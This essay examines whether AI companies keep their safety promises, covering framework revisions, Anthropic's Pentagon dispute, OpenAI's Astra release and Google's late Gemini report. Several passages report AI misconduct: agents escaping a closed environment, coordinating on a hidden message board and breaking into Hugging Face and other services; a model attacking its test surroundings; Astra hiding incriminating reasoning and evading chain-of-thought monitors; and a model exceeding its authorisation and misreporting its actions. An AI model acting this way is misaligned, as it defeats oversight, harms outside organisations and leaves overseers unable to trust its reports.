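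OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, rated a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. Under it, OpenAI would not release a model whose risk remained above medium after safeguards, or continue developing one whose risk remained above high. In April 2025, OpenAI kept only the high and critical levels and redefined them as capability thresholds that require safeguards. It also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, saying it would handle that risk through its rules for users and for its models' behaviour.

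The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework added a clause allowing the company to "adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It also promised not to meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and to stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions make the clause harder to abuse than a simple right to match the least careful competitor, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

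Two months before introducing the clause, OpenAI had warned that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, so the rules were due to apply soon. But when the company launched its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the model as having reached the High threshold for biology and added the safeguards without using the clause.

The next rewrite came in response to the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the breach and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated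 what the model could do. It now required automatic monitoring whenever it trained its most capable models with reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed.

OpenAI did not loosen the Critical threshold before Astra reached it, even though the 2025 framework told the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company paused some of its work, and on 1 September it declared in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first of its models to meet the existing threshold. This counts against the view that companies always change a rule before it constrains them. But OpenAI also decided which safeguards were adequate, while it was preparing to release the model.

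### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind promised less from the start. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, it said it would respond to a lack of safeguards by pausing development or release, or by taking other precautions such as more precise tests. The second version, in February 2025, presented the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Google DeepMind wrote that its own use of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It reasoned that one company's safeguards do little for society if a rival offers the same dangerous ability without them. Anthropic made much the same argument a year later and attracted far more criticism, probably because people had expected more of it.

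In the third version of its safety framework, released in September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and extended its safety reviews to some models that only its own staff would use.

In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing any model that crossed its "critical" threshold and could not be made safer. But a model crossed the threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, such as a new kind of biological attack. If a rival's model already made the attack possible, Meta's would not uniquely enable it. The promise therefore depended on competitors' models, even though the framework had no separate clause about them.

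### The end of bans on military use

Companies have also withdrawn promises about who may use their models. OpenAI's usage rules prohibited "military and warfare" applications until January 2024, when the company deleted the phrase but kept a ban on developing weapons. It said it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work, such as defending software against attack, suited its mission. In November 2024 Meta exempted American national security agencies and their contractors from the ban on military use of its Llama models. Anthropic began making exceptions for selected government agencies that year, but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that later led to its dispute with the Pentagon.

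Google's reversal was the largest. It drew up a list of forbidden uses of its AI in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. The list ruled out using AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. When Google deleted it in February 2025, Hassabis and a senior colleague, James Manyika, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Google now promises human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, having already given one to OpenAI.

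### Learning or retreat

| Commitment | Original wording in brief | Wording after the change | Date | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: pause | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Delay only with a clear lead or if all close rivals are careful; otherwise "strongly consider" it | February and April 2026 | Pausing alone could leave careless rivals in front |
| Anthropic: security | ASL-3 covers most skilled insiders | It excludes them | May 2025 | Theft by insiders adds little to the biological risk |
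| Anthropic: automated research | Explain how risks have been reduced once a model can replace a junior researcher | Higher threshold, at which most further duties begin | February to July 2026 | The threshold is hard to define |
| OpenAI: release | No release above "medium" risk | Safeguards at two thresholds, adjustable if a rival lacks them | April 2025 | The risks from rivals' models may change |
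| Google DeepMind: safeguards | Hold development or release, or take other precautions | Adoption may depend on other developers | February 2025 | Safeguards work only if all developers have them |
| OpenAI: military use | No military or warfare use | No weapons development | January 2024 | Clearer rules; some security work fits the mission |
| Google: military use | No weapons | Human oversight and respect for international law | February 2025 | Democracies should lead in AI |

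The companies describe their revisions as learning from experience, while critics see them as retreats from promises that were about to become burdensome. A company that is only learning can be expected to make some rules stricter and to explain its revisions by citing something it has discovered, whereas one that is retreating can be expected to loosen rules shortly before they would have applied.

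OpenAI's monitoring rule fits the first description very well, because the company found a dangerous gap and accepted a substantial burden to close it. Anthropic's longer testing interval and the trust's new powers also look like learning. The narrowing of ASL-3 security fits the second description better. So does the removal of the threshold for replacing a junior researcher, which Anthropic dropped just as it was losing confidence that its models fell below it. The companies that lifted bans on military work had changed their minds about whether to do it, and did not claim to have found it less dangerous than they had thought.

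The end of the pause commitment can be seen as both learning and retreat. Anthropic learned that its tests could not settle whether a model was dangerous, and it explained the change openly before reaching the higher thresholds. But it also learned that keeping the promise might delay it by years, and it did not substitute a smaller promise that it could keep, such as a pause of a fixed number of weeks. Retreat seems to explain more of what Anthropic removed than learning does, though learning seems to explain more of what it added.

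In the November 2026 essay, Amodei called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing it down. By then, Anthropic had postponed the training of its next model from November to January to improve its security and other safeguards, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Amodei presented the delay as voluntary, and Anthropic could have gone ahead in November without breaking any promise in its policy.

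## Cases in which keeping a promise was costly

A company can avoid choosing between a rule and its own interests by rewriting the rule before the two conflict. On a few occasions since 2025, an AI developer has faced something close to that choice, with a contract, a launch date or a powerful customer at stake. The full four-part test can be applied to these cases, including its hardest question, whether the company would have acted the same way without the promise.

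### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, the military's terms of use were looser than an ordinary customer's and allowed it to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But the terms had always prohibited two uses, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists as mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This commitment was specific enough to break, because anyone who reads the contract can see whether the prohibitions are still there, even if people disagree about where surveillance becomes mass surveillance.

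In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put similar wording in all its AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each. On surveillance, he argued that the law has not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. On weapons, he objected mainly that current models are too unreliable and that proper guardrails don't exist yet. He thought fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and had offered to help the Pentagon make them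 more reliable.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, and he signed the formal designation in early March.

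### What the refusal cost

Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the government's response put much more at risk. In court filings quoted in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, the company's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the response could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The head of its public-sector business expected an immediate loss of more than $150 million in annual revenue from defence contracts. One financial technology company halved a $10 million contract because of the dispute, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with the company.

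These figures are probably on the high side, because Anthropic had to persuade a judge that it was suffering serious harm. The government replied that the company's valuation had risen and that agencies had not yet terminated its contracts. Judge Rita Lin answered that this was because she had suspended the measures in March. The actual loss is therefore probably far below Rao's estimate, but Amodei could not have known this when he refused.

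Anthropic now warns investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, Nolan reports. The company also says its position on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Two courts, two accounts

The government relied on two different laws to exclude Anthropic, and two courts have reached opposite results. On 27 August Lin ruled that the measures before her violated the company's rights to free speech and due process. She did not believe the government really feared sabotage. Days before Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, he had threatened to treat it as essential to national security, and the day after the designation an under-secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a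 deal. The government also produced nothing to rebut evidence that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it.

On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's use of the other law by two votes to one. The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude itself, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to do so, because it has reversed three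 major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018.

The two decisions have left Anthropic in roughly the position MeriTalk described after the first rulings in April. The company cannot have Pentagon contracts, and defence contractors cannot use Claude in their Pentagon work, but other agencies can still buy it.

The courts also disagree about why the government acted against Anthropic. Lin concluded that it was retaliating for the company's public criticism. The appeals court decided that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. If Lin is right, Anthropic might have lost only the contract had it kept its restrictions quietly. The appeals court's view implies that any supplier insisting on similar limits risks the same treatment, even without public criticism.

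In May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, gave the judges another reason for blacklisting Anthropic: a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Economic theory treats a record of keeping costly promises as an asset, but with this customer the record counted against Anthropic, because a supplier that will lose money over one principle may later adopt another.

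### Would Anthropic have refused anyway?

Anthropic's competitors faced the same demand. Hegseth told Anthropic that his other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's talks collapsed. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", though he later apologised for the message's tone. The contrast is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to give up more than its rivals for these limits. It is weaker evidence that the limits changed Anthropic's behaviour, because its founders might have refused the demand even without contract terms on surveillance or weapons.

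The existing wording probably made some difference. Because the restrictions were already in the contract, the Pentagon had to ask Anthropic to remove them, and Amodei had to make a decision that his staff would hear about. Without them, the military could have started using Claude for surveillance without asking anyone. Amodei also made it steadily harder to retreat by taking his position in public. After Hegseth's announcement, Anthropic said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its mind, and several employees had already publicly praised Amodei for standing on principle, according to Common Dreams. If he had then given in, he might have lost some of the people who joined the company because of such principles.

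The limits were also narrower than some of the praise for them suggested. They protect only Americans from mass surveillance, although Anthropic's charter names humanity as the beneficiary, and Amodei supports using AI for lawful intelligence work on foreigners. The military already uses Claude to plan operations. When the Pentagon complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned its use in one, Amodei confirmed that the company had no objection. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) offered to keep supplying the armed forces "at nominal cost" during "major combat operations" until they could switch to another provider. Someone who opposes the use of AI in war could fairly say that Anthropic refused certain uses of Claude without questioning whether it should work for the military at all.

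The military could also break the two limits even if they stay in the contract, because Anthropic cannot see what it asks Claude to do and has no technical means of enforcing them. The refusal shows that a frontier developer will accept a large loss to keep a restriction in a contract, even one it cannot enforce. It may do little to reduce government surveillance, since the Pentagon can use another company's model.

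### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives a fairly precise definition of a Critical ability to carry out cyberattacks. As set out in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model meets the threshold in either of two ways:

- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, and write working attacks that exploit them, without human help.
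- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when someone gives it only a general goal.

The rule that then applies is to halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. This rule is much less precise, because OpenAI decides what is adequate. The company also had strong reasons not to stop. Astra was its most capable model, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

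On 6 August 2026, after a few days of testing, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It released the model four weeks later.

| Date | What OpenAI did | How this compares with the framework |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced the finding and stopped work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | It acted before confirming the rating, but it did not stop all work on Astra |
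| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models, with the largest planned run still on hold | The pause covered more than Astra, so it went further than the framework required |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run | Allowed, if the new safeguards were adequate |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | Allowed; OpenAI was the judge |
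| 3 September | Released Astra, with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber abilities | Allowed, on the same judgment |

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads "halt". On a strict reading, all development of Astra should have stopped, and it did not. But the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified safeguards, not until it has finished building them. OpenAI listed its new controls in the same announcement as the finding, so it could argue that the required halt ended almost immediately, in which case it did more than it had promised.

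### The break-in as a rival cause

OpenAI's two-week training pause seems to have been a response to the Hugging Face break-in rather than a result of the framework, although it became public soon after the finding about Astra. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had paused certain training "for two weeks after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident", in which Astra had no part. Staff had also told a security conference that OpenAI was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they spoke on 5 August, the day before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra.

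Even without a framework, OpenAI had plenty of reason to pause after the break-in. Its agents had got into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, after months of leaving one another notes on a message board that staff did not know about. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it happened. The company faced worried employees, an angry victim and later a lawsuit from California. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more OpenAI researchers would have left if the company had not paused.

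OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The break-in could still have caused the pause, which was separate from the safeguards. OpenAI named both the break-in and Astra as reasons for the wider slowdown.

The framework more plausibly explains the measures that applied only to Astra. On 7 August OpenAI began using software tools to monitor every use of Astra, not only its training and evaluation. It also imposed its strictest security on any work involving the model, and a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration of plans to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* describes this as possibly the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. Still, a less capable OpenAI model had just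 attacked five other organisations, so the company would probably have taken extra care with Astra even without a threshold.

Anthropic, which in February had dropped its own promise to pause, did not slow down. A few days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said that the safeguards described in a 186-page report made a pause unnecessary. The comparison with OpenAI, which still had a rule about halting, is imperfect because the two companies had different accidents. OpenAI had more to repair because its agents had broken out of a closed environment, whereas Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems after someone mistakenly gave them an internet connection.

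### How much the delay cost

Nobody outside OpenAI knows when it had planned to release Astra. The finding of 7 August can explain a delay of at most 27 days, or less if the model would not have been ready for release that day. OpenAI said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small amount for a company that raises tens of billions of dollars.

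OpenAI warned that the safeguards would also sometimes stop customers' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), a ChatGPT user may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but a task run through the company's API stops.

The delay brought some measurable improvements. OpenAI built a test based on the break-in, in which a model given very hard tasks could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving them. Sol, the publicly released model involved in the Hugging Face attack, tried to do so in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for Sol. These are OpenAI's own tests, and training rather than the delay may account for much of the gain.

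OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra is better than Sol at controlling this reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released Astra, its first Critical model, even though one of its main safeguards worked less well on Astra than on Sol. The company considered the risk acceptable because Astra broke rules less often than Sol. A more cautious judge might have delayed the release, but the framework did not provide for an independent judge.

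The threshold probably delayed Astra by a few days to a few weeks and made its release more careful. It did not stop OpenAI from developing the model or from completing the whole process in less than a month.

At the end of September, news broke that OpenAI had halted another rollout over safety concerns. This was almost certainly a different model, because Astra had been widely available since the 3rd. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* does not name it, but the scientists quoted there discuss a model that did not reliably stay within what a user had authorised or reliably report what it had done. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies groups of AI agents at City St George's, University of London, described it as a model that "has not met its safety threshold".

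This second decision may be better evidence than the first of a lasting change at OpenAI. It came about ten weeks after the break-in, and the faults concerned the kind of behaviour that OpenAI had promised in August to test for more strictly. But the company had published too little for outsiders to tell how badly the model had failed or which rule had stopped it. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, welcomed the decision but thought such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process.

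### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

A company can also hold back a product without having promised to. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would offer a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work through Project Glasswing. Government agencies and selected partners could use it to find and repair weaknesses in important software, but the general public could not. In June the company released a safer version more widely. Its head of product management, Dianne Penn, told Axios that Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative" with that launch.

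Anthropic's safety framework did not clearly require it to restrict the release of Mythos. The framework's promises to delay apply to models that could automate AI research, which is not judged by skill at cyberattacks. The only public commitment that clearly covered Mythos was the very general promise to develop AI responsibly, which the company could have claimed to meet with a much less cautious release. The restriction is therefore little evidence of whether promises constrain Anthropic, but it does show that the company will forgo some sales for about two months when it thinks a model is dangerous.

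Those sales are hard to value, and the restriction also had commercial advantages. If criminals had used Mythos to attack hospitals or banks, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and possibly new laws. The limited release also helped its relations with Washington. Ten days after the announcement, Amodei discussed Mythos with White House officials in talks that Anthropic called "productive and constructive", while the company was suing the same administration over the Pentagon's blacklist. Lin later cited the government's interest in the model as a reason to doubt that the government considered Anthropic a threat.

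Five months later, OpenAI similarly reserved Astra's most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders afterwards. This could be the race to the top that Amodei describes, in which one company's caution becomes the norm. The two companies could equally have reached the same conclusion independently about a danger that would hurt them both.

### The delayed training run

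On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, a purer example of voluntary restraint. The delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Unlike most of the industry's proposals for slowing down, it did not depend on what rivals did.

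Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, estimated the delay's effect on the whole field. In their model, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones the arrival of dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of its length. The small effect makes sense because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and its competitors have not stopped. The estimate also supports the economists' argument that a developer cannot slow the race much on its own.

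This estimate measures the delay's benefit to the rest of the world but not the harm to Anthropic. Six weeks could matter a great deal to a company whose customers will switch to whichever model is best. But the delay may do Anthropic little harm if it can use the computing power for other research in the meantime. Outsiders also did not know when the company had planned to start, so they have to rely on its statement that the run is late.

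Anthropic announced at the same time that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause could cost more than the training delay, since a finished model earns nothing until it is released. The pause has no end date, and Anthropic will decide when the filters are good enough. If Anthropic ends it early after a rival releases a much better model, that would suggest that commercial pressure had prevailed, though Anthropic could say that the filters had improved.

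No earlier promise required Amodei to delay training, so a promise cannot have caused the delay. He had reasons for it besides caution. He was asking governments to control the pace of the whole industry, and that request is more persuasive from someone who has already slowed down. Economists would call the delay a costly signal, but he gave up fairly little if the forecasters are right that it changes little.

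### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google failed to keep a much less demanding promise when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the White House commitments of 2023, it had agreed to publish a report on every significant new model it released to the public, including the results of its safety tests. At Seoul in 2024, it had also promised to be open about how it was carrying out its safety framework. On 25 March 2025, it released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, without any safety report.

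The delay lasted 22 days. Within the first week, anyone could use the model for free in Google's Gemini app, and from early April developers could pay to build products on it. On 16 April Google published a six-page model card, a document describing a model and its tests. Critics complained that it contained almost nothing about dangerous abilities, and Google added more detail at the end of the month. Google published a full technical report in June, when it declared the model ready for general use.

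Google explained that the March version was experimental. The company said it released such versions in a limited way to gather feedback, had already tested the model for safety, and would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. This reasoning has some merit, because a model can change between its first trial and its final version, and a report on the trial version would soon be out of date.

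The White House commitment covered public releases, whether or not the product was finished, and people can misuse an experimental model as easily as a final one. If labelling a model "experimental" postpones the duty to report, a company can postpone it for as long as it likes. The missing information also mattered. By June, Google's tests showed that a newer version of the model had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks, although it had not reached the threshold.

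In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments and that outside testers had examined its models. The dispute is hard to settle because neither pledge gave a deadline. Google could say that it had kept its word late, since it published a safety report, but its critics could reply that the report was of little use once the public had been using the model for three weeks.

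Google could have kept the promise on time with little sacrifice. It was going to write the report anyway, so it needed only to write it sooner or launch the model up to three weeks later. Launching later would have meant giving up a brief lead over its rivals, and Google was evidently unwilling to do that for a document few customers would read. OpenAI also found a way around the duty to report in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying that the model was not a frontier model.

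Journalists had been asking about the missing report for about two weeks before Google published the first card, so the pledge may have had some influence by giving critics a standard to cite. But Google would probably have published something by June even if it had never signed.

### What a few public cases can show

| Case | Was the promise specific? | What it cost to keep, or to act without one | Did the company keep it? | Would it have acted the same way anyway? |
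|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's limits on military use | Yes | Up to $200 million, plus other lost sales | Yes | Quite possibly |
| OpenAI's rule for Critical models | The threshold was; the safeguards were not | A delay of up to 27 days, and computing power | Arguably | Training pause: probably. Special treatment of Astra: perhaps not |
| Anthropic's restriction of Mythos | No specific promise | About two months of wider sales | Does not apply | Yes |
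| Anthropic's training delay | No promise | At least six weeks on one model | Does not apply | Yes |
| Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | It specified a report but no deadline | Faster writing or a launch up to three weeks later | Late, at best | Probably, by June |

Anthropic accepted a large loss to keep a promise, while Google failed to keep one that required little, so the size of the sacrifice alone does not predict whether a company will keep its word. A breach would have been more visible at Anthropic, which would have had to delete a clause that its chief executive had publicly defended, in front of employees who cared about it. Google only had to publish nothing for a while and call the model experimental. Two cases are not enough to establish a rule, but they fit economists' expectation that a company is less likely to keep a promise when outsiders cannot easily tell that it has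 been broken.

A success rate calculated from this table would be misleading, because the cases became public in different ways. Companies announced the Astra pause, the Mythos restriction and the training delay themselves, and they have good reason to publicise their restraint. A company would not announce that it had launched a model despite a doubtful test result. The Pentagon dispute became public because both sides aired their views during negotiations, and a lawsuit then brought out the emails. Google's lapse came to light because outsiders can see when a report is missing, though they can rarely tell when a company has shortened a test.

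This selection leaves out successes as well as failures. If a product manager drops a risky feature because it would breach the safety framework, the public will probably never hear about it. Kolter's testimony that his committee had twice asked OpenAI for a delay became public only because Musk sued the company. There may be many more unreported decisions of this kind, or almost none.

Although the cases are few, they make it implausible that frontier developers always abandon a principle when keeping it would harm their business (the Pentagon dispute) or always keep a promise when doing so is easy (Gemini 2.5 Pro). They provide much less evidence about the situation that worries people most, in which keeping a promise means a long delay that gives a rival a lasting lead. None of the delays lasted longer than about three months, and none gave a rival such a lead. Karnofsky thought that Anthropic's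 original safety rules might have required a pause of years, but no company has paused for anything like that long.

A fairer sample would include every frontier model released after a chosen date, whether or not anyone had complained about it. Outsiders could already study safety reports this way, by comparing each model's launch date with the date of its report, but they could not study delays. For that they would need to know when each company first planned to launch, which tests worried its staff and who argued for waiting. Only people inside the companies, or inspectors with access to their records, have that information.

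## Budgets, staff accounts and outside inspections

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by senior researchers Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI far more intelligent than people. The company promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Only insiders could check whether it kept that promise. Within a year both leaders had resigned and the team no longer existed.

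### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

The 20% promise covered only the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company did not say when in the four years the team would get its share. As an invented example, suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing, so the team was due 20. If the company used 100 units in the first year and tripled its use each year, it would use 4,000 units over the four years, and the team's share would be 0.5% of that. A growing company would therefore have found the promise easier to keep each year.

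OpenAI still seems to have fallen short from the start. In May 2024, Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team as saying that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes Leike's public statement, made when he resigned, that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute".

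In reply, Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and the company said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups. Neither statement included how much computing the team had received. According to Fortune (2024), Altman announced later that month that he would lead a new Safety and Security Committee. Kolter now chairs the committee, and Altman is not on it.

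Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, and Fortune's sources were anonymous and may all have come from the same small group. But they made a specific claim about a number that OpenAI knew, and OpenAI could have refuted it by publishing the number. OpenAI's one technical defence is that the four years run until July 2027, so it could still claim to have delivered the computing by then, especially since it decides which research counts.

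### Safety staffing and spending

Fortune (2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that about half of the company's safety-focused staff had left in the few months up to August 2024. Kokotajlo had resigned that April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on AGI's risks, and said that the company's communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what they could publish. OpenAI did not comment.

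OpenAI has since broken up other safety teams. In August 2026 it dissolved the Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an automated summary of press coverage. In the same month, OpenAI slowed its work on Astra under its Preparedness Framework. Dissolving a team therefore doesn't prove that a company is doing less safety work, but it does leave outsiders with nobody in particular to hold responsible.

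Few figures are available for 2025 and 2026, and none of the main developers seems to publish its safety spending or staff numbers regularly. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. One known figure is that OpenAI's new monitoring adds 20% to the computing used in some training runs. This is separate from the 20% promised in 2023 and is probably harder to withhold. Managers can refuse a research team's request for chips without delaying other work, but under the new rule a training run cannot go ahead without the monitoring.

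*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an exchange about Anthropic's priorities between Nathan Calvin, of the campaign group Encode, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin listed Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power and its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei answered with a list of safety measures that had lost the company sales, including strict filters on biology and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. In Mowshowitz's summary, neither list includes the share of Anthropic's computing that goes to safety. Even a published share would need a definition of safety research, because training a model not to leak customers' data could count as safety research or as ordinary product work.

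### OpenAI's exit agreements

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company. He expected the refusal to cost him his shares, which made up about 85% of his family's net worth. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to disparage it or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

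Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, but Piper then found his signature on company documents from 2023 that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. He may have signed them without reading every clause. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

The agreements make it harder to infer anything from the silence of people who left before then. An employee who left quietly in 2022 may have had no complaints, or may have kept them private to protect a large block of shares.

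Other companies have used similar agreements. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that some of the company's severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms. He said Anthropic was removing the terms because they conflicted with its mission, and that it had never tied them to vested shares. The Future of Life Institute judged Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but found that the company undermined it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

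In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories for accusing OpenAI of recklessness but offering few details. This is a fair criticism of the letter as evidence, but the signatories were arguing that confidentiality agreements stopped them from giving details. Whistleblowers in some places have since gained legal protection.

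### Resignations in 2025 and 2026

People who resign over safety often express general unease without naming a promise the company broke. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but he didn't identify a decision that Anthropic had got wrong. Steven Adler, who announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI, was worried about the whole industry and said that the pace of AI development terrified him.

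Other departures followed disagreements over particular decisions. KFGO, an American radio station, summarised two from OpenAI in early 2026. One researcher quit over the company's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT, which she thought could lead it to manipulate users. Altman had called advertising a last resort in 2024 but had never ruled it out. OpenAI also dismissed a safety executive who had opposed the release of AI erotica. It said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". In March Caitlin Kalinowski, who ran OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over its deal with the Pentagon because she thought the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons needed more deliberation.

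People who stay have different biases. Most own shares that would lose value in a scandal, so a warning from one of them deserves some extra weight. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher publicly put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). But Amodei has given a similar estimate, so the researcher was hardly contradicting the company.

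### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

The most serious dispute over staff began when OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and that OpenAI had asked to investigate the break-in independently.

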